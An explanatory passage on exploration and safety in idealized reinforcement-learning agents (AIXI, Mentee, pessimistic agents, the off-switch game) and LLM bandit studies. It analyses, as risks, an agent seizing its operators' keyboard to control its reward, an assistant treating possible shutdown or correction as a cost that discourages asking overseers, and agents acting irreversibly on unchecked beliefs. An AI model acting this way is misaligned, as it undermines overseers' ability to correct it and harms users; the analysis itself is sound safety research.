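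Nobody has defined a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely when a short program lets one simulate the other. He looked for the share of time spent at each machine in the long run, but no such stable distribution exists.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. This would exclude some bad priors, such as Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior", under which an agent with a fixed last period m regards all policies as equally good. The machine that produces this prior needs m extra bits to simulate the standard one, so a lifetime of a million periods would make it easy to reject. The dogmatic prior would be harder to reject, because by their figures its machine needs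 only 2 extra bits when ε is 0.25, and 7 when ε is 0.01. The standard machine also needs few extra bits to simulate that machine if π is simple, and "always press left" is very simple. The proposal also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard.

Lengthening every program by at most two bits adds little to the bound on the errors of an agent that only predicts, but the same change can determine every action AIXI takes.

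On a natural machine, a program for "left is fatal" should be about as long as one for "right is fatal", so the two threats would roughly cancel, but only until the agent acts. Suppose each threat starts with a probability of 0.3, and there is no threat with probability 0.4. If the agent presses left and survives, the first threat is ruled out and the probability of the second rises to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, before the agent has ever pressed right. Whether a sensible prior would give such threats enough weight to stop exploration is still an open question.

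### Exploration by universal agents in recent work

Most recent authors accept that AIXI may explore too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to settings with several learning agents, cites both Orseau's results and the dogmatic prior. It recommends adding a separate exploration component, such as Thompson sampling.

*Quantum AIXI* still credits the classical agent with two older guarantees, Pareto optimality and self-optimisation. Neither is a reason to expect good exploration in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any two policies that behave differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first and punishes the second when their actions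 differ. The self-optimising guarantee applies only to classes in which some policy learns to behave optimally after every possible history, and the class of all computable environments isn't one of them.

Catt and coauthors introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, in 2023. It predicts the value of its own future behaviour, instead of planning through every possible future, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) proposes that Self-AIXI should also seek empowerment, roughly the amount of influence it has over what it will observe. The paper relies on the 2023 proof that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, and concludes that the new agent keeps AIXI's optimality while exploring better early on.

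This argument relies on the 2023 paper's attempt to prove that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), following Wyeth's 2025 criticism, finds to rest on unjustified assumptions. Even if the convergence result were sound, it would not answer Orseau, because it compares the value of Self-AIXI's policy with the best possible value when both are calculated under the mixture ξ, that is, by the agent's own beliefs. An agent that presses the left button forever can have a gap of zero by that measure while earning half of what the real environment offers.

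The 2026 paper instead makes Self-AIXI choose at random with a small fixed probability. With that change, the paper proves without the disputed assumptions that the agent comes close to the best value in the long run. The agent can't reach the best value exactly because it never stops experimenting, and the shortfall depends on how often it experiments.

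## Whether giving up on experiments makes an idealized AI agent safer

An agent that never stops taking occasional random actions will eventually find the best action available to it, but it will also take every dangerous one. AIXI stops exploring at some point, which may protect it. But an agent can also stop asking people what they want, and a false belief about that may then last as long as the doctor's false belief about the new treatment.

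### Why endless exploration is dangerous

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability one to the best value attainable from its current position. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that, for any given event, such an agent eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

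Suppose an agent works in a laboratory where it can earn at most 0.8 per period. One cabinet has a 1% chance of exploding and destroying the agent each time the agent opens it. The agent opens the cabinet nine times, finds nothing useful and decides never to open it again.

Another computable environment is identical up to the tenth opening, after which every reward is 1. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it never opens the cabinet a tenth time in either. In the second environment it earns at most 0.8 forever when it could have earned 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any number of openings, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep opening the cabinet forever. Such an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 openings and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

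Cohen and colleagues use a pair of environments to show that an optimal agent can't stop exploring. Orseau used a similar pair to show that AIXI isn't optimal because it stops exploring.

The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that already earned almost 1 per period would have nothing to gain from the cabinet. The theorem also assumes that the danger recurs infinitely often, in a recognizable situation where some fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the agent is optimal only on average over time, the theorem covers only dangers present in a lasting share of periods.

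The definition of optimality doesn't penalize the agent for destroying itself. It compares the agent's policy with the best one available from its current position, and once the agent is destroyed, every policy is equally worthless, so the agent counts as optimal.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agent destroys itself. If the agent opened the cabinet only in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would open it 20 times in the first million periods and have an 18% chance of destroying itself. An agent with a short working life might therefore run little risk.

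One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may also decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which they say "seems like reasonable behavior".

But their theorem doesn't show that AIXI is safe. AIXI stops exploring only when stopping maximizes its own expected reward. Suppose it earns 0.5 per period and thinks an untried button has a 2% chance of raising this to 1 forever, a 1% chance of causing an explosion that destroys it, and otherwise no effect. It will press the button. If the explosion would also kill people, their deaths affect AIXI's choice only if they would lower its reward.

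### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It usually takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its beliefs. To explore, it lets a mentor, who might be a human, choose the action.

Mentee has one prior over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. It calculates how much it expects its beliefs to change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler number, if the mentor takes over for stretches of various lengths. The more it expects to learn per period, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor.

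With probability one, the chance that Mentee defers falls towards zero. Its priors have finite entropy, which limits the total information it can expect to gain. If it kept deferring with at least some fixed probability, it would eventually gain more than that limit. In a two-armed bandit problem with uniform priors, for example, the expected information from trying an arm again is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times it has been tried.

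Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it accurately predicts the results of the mentor's policy. It also accurately predicts the results of its own policy, so it would notice if the mentor's were better. Both proofs require that the priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent's horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant δ.

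They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells gave rewards, and others trapped the agent permanently at a reward of −30 per period. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor did. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee, since few real mentors know where all the dangers are.

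Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring. It may wrongly conclude from what it has seen that an untried action is safe, and take it for the reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, provided the mentor is safe.

Mentee's guarantee also concerns only the distant future. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) obtain a stronger kind of result under standard online-learning assumptions. Their agent can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. Even when some mistakes are irreversible, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of periods. Regret is measured against what the agent could have earned from the beginning, so an early irreversible loss would keep adding to it.

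### Pessimism about untried actions

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that Mentee leaves open. The paper's agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their total probability to exceed a fixed threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward under those hypotheses is highest.

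Suppose an agent has three hypotheses with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar action is worth 0.5 under all of them, while a new one is worth 0.9, 0.1 and 0 respectively. An agent that averages over the hypotheses values the new action at about 0.82 and takes it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 considers only the first two hypotheses, values the new action at 0.1, the lower of its two values, and takes the familiar one.

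Because such an agent avoids experiments, it too needs a mentor. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs. If, under those hypotheses, the mentor would beat the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if every policy's worst-case value is zero. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

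Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider a hypothesis that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. If this hypothesis has prior weight w_E, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / w_E.

As long as E hasn't happened, the evidence can't distinguish this hypothesis from the truth. So if β is high enough, the agent keeps considering it and assigns a worst case of zero to any action that would cause E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but the agent's hypotheses must be rich enough to include one in which E is detected and punished.

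With w_E = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, the bound is 1%. If w_E is one in a million, 1 − β must be a thousand times smaller to keep the bound at 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with much more weight on the truth and proportionally more on the matching hypothesis.

The punishing hypothesis works like a dogmatic prior, except that it keeps the agent close to what a trusted mentor has done. (Cohen and Hutter don't make this comparison.) The hypothesis also discourages beneficial novelties, such as a new vaccine, because the theorem holds whether E is good or bad.

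The agent can end up behaving differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, if it can recognize such actions with the computing power its hypotheses allow.

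### When the agent stops asking

The pessimistic agent and Mentee both ask for help less and less often. Whether that is safe depends on what they still don't know when they stop asking.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason for an uncertain agent to leave decisions to people. A robot whose goal is to maximize a human's utility can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to its planned action being worth 10 to her and probability 0.1 to it being worth −20. Acting without asking is then worth 7 on average. If she knows what she wants, she will allow the action only if it is good for her, so letting her decide is worth 9 on average.

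The advantage of 2 comes entirely from the robot's doubt. If the probability it assigns to the action being bad falls to 0.001, the advantage falls to 0.02, and even a slight delay may outweigh it. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it has no reason to let her decide, even if the action is actually bad.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant that has formed a view of what its users want. In this constructed example, asking them costs c and gives a conclusive answer. If the assistant's view is mistaken, acting on it costs L in every period. If the assistant gives probability q to being mistaken, asking is worthwhile only when

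qL / (1 − δ) > c.

With c = 1, L = 20 and δ = 0.9, the total loss from a mistake is 200, so the assistant asks only if q is above 0.005. Suppose q has fallen to 0.004. Asking would reduce the expected loss by 0.8, which is less than c, so the assistant doesn't ask. Without other evidence of what users want, it makes the same decision in every later period. If its view is wrong, it will keep acting on it and lose 20 per period.

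A well-calibrated assistant will rarely make this mistake about any one question. But if it has 1,000 such views, each with a 0.4% chance of being wrong, it should expect four to be wrong and still won't ask about any of them.

A reasonable prior limits the risk that the assistant stops asking while it is mistaken. It stops when the odds against its being mistaken exceed 199 to 1. If it gave the truth a prior probability of one half, Ville's inequality implies that it has at most about a 0.5% chance of ever reaching those odds in error. If the prior probability was only 0.01, the limit is about 50%. If it was below 0.005, the assistant never asks. If the prior excludes the truth, no answer could correct the assistant.

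Patience also helps, as it did for the prospector, because the threshold for q falls to 0.0005 at δ = 0.99 and 0.00005 at δ = 0.999.

But L measures the loss by the assistant's own objective. If users lose 20 per period and the objective includes only 2 of that, the threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.05. If it includes only 0.1, the threshold is 1, so the assistant wouldn't ask no matter how likely it thought a mistake was. Greater patience would lower the threshold, unless the objective includes none of the loss.

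The assistant also measures the cost c itself. If an answer might lead people to switch it off or change its objective, the assistant may count the reward it would lose as part of the cost of asking. This is an inference from the formula, but it makes Good's theorem less reassuring, because an answer that changes what people do to the assistant isn't free, and the theorem guarantees only that the assistant won't refuse free information.

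### Which experiments an agent can safely give up

Opening the cabinet could destroy the agent, while asking a question usually takes a little time. A safe agent would give up experiments that could destroy it and keep asking questions. Bayes-optimality alone doesn't ensure this, because the agent gives up any experiment whose expected losses, by its own calculation, exceed its expected benefits. This conclusion and the comparisons that follow are inferences from the results above, not published theorems.

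It also matters whether people can undo the agent's mistakes. If the assistant misunderstands them, but they notice and correct it after ten periods, they lose 200 and the problem ends. If it acts on its false view in the first period by deleting their only records, correcting it later won't restore them. Stopping experiments early is therefore most dangerous when the agent can act irreversibly on a belief it no longer checks.

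Aghion and colleagues proved that an optimal agent whose prior includes the truth learns the true results of the actions it settles on. So if the results the assistant observes include users' reactions, it can't remain wrong forever about how they react to what it does, though it can remain wrong about how they would react to something else. It can also misinterpret their reactions, for instance by taking silence for approval.

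For other beliefs, the experiment that would settle the question is itself dangerous. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose reward is a number that operators in Oxford type on a keyboard. One hypothesis is that the reward is whatever number gets typed, and another is that it is how satisfied the operators are. The two hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the operators type honestly. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would consider both hypotheses and leave the keyboard alone, because the second predicts a low reward for taking it over. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument is informal.

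The operators are better off if this agent never resolves its doubt, whereas the assistant's users benefit when the assistant learns which hypothesis is true. Both agents may lack evidence because their usual actions don't reveal the answer. But the assistant's users can tell it what they want without letting it do anything dangerous.

An overseer can supply the missing evidence only if her answers are reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who decides using a noisy estimate of her own utility.

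Suppose the assistant's q is 0.02 and the overseer's answers are wrong 5% of the time. If she says the assistant is mistaken, the probability that it is mistaken rises only to about 28%. If it would also lose 20 per period by changing course wrongly, it wouldn't change course on that one answer, so a single question is worth nothing. But if it asks again after such an answer and gets the same reply, the probability rises to 88%. Planning to ask a second time when necessary is therefore worthwhile, because it gains about 3.1 on average and the assistant loses only about 1.07 by asking. If the overseer would repeat her first error, however, the second answer adds nothing and the assistant has no reason to ask at all.

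An overseer may also be able to show what is safe but not explain it. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complex and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if the agent proposed it. In such cases, the mentor's approval is weaker evidence of safety than the fact that the mentor has often taken the same actions.

When an overseer does have the answer, she can lower the cost of asking or volunteer the answer. At q = 0.004, the assistant values the answer at 0.8, so it would ask if she lowered the cost from 1 to below 0.8. If she is more patient than the assistant, or cares about losses its objective leaves out, she has reason to volunteer the answer long after it has stopped asking.

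### How close trained systems come

Recent language models often settle on one option early, but not always for the reasons a Bayes-optimal agent would. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), models delegated arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Over 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and a smaller Qwen model usually committed to one helper within the first few, and frequently to the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three other models, which could answer only with a single letter and so had no room to reason. They mostly chose the better of two arms when one paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%, but rarely rechecked the worse arm. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the names of the options sometimes influenced choices more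 than the rewards did, even when the rewards had no randomness. Training can make early abandonment more common. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a Qwen model for matching the choices of an upper-confidence-bound rule. The model's average reward rose, but in 5 of 64 runs it never chose the best of five arms after round 50, compared with none before training and 2 for the rule itself. This measure of abandonment, called suffix failure, was introduced by Akshay Krishnamurthy and coauthors in 2024. The trained model usually described a formula in which an unused arm's bonus doesn't grow with time, so nothing brings the model back to that arm. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that small agents trained on many related tasks came closer to the ideal, behaving much like Bayes-optimal agents on prediction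 and bandit tasks.

Choi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compare language models with standard exploration rules, not with the Bayes-optimal policy, which also abandons good arms. Their results therefore don't show how much of the models' early commitment is a mistake. But AIXI's decision to stop experimenting can be defended on the grounds that another experiment isn't worthwhile by its own beliefs. That defence doesn't apply to a model that chooses an option for its name, because such a model isn't weighing what it could learn against the reward it would give up.

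Designers can change how much a system explores. Choi and colleagues found that telling models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing helpers at random, while a separate algorithm that favours less-tested helpers improved results. In *Semantic Bandits*, however, changing the prompt made the model explore more. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modifies the training so that agents become sensitive to risk and behave differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge. A designer might use these methods to make a system ask people more often without making it try more dangerous actions, but none of these experiments tests that combination.
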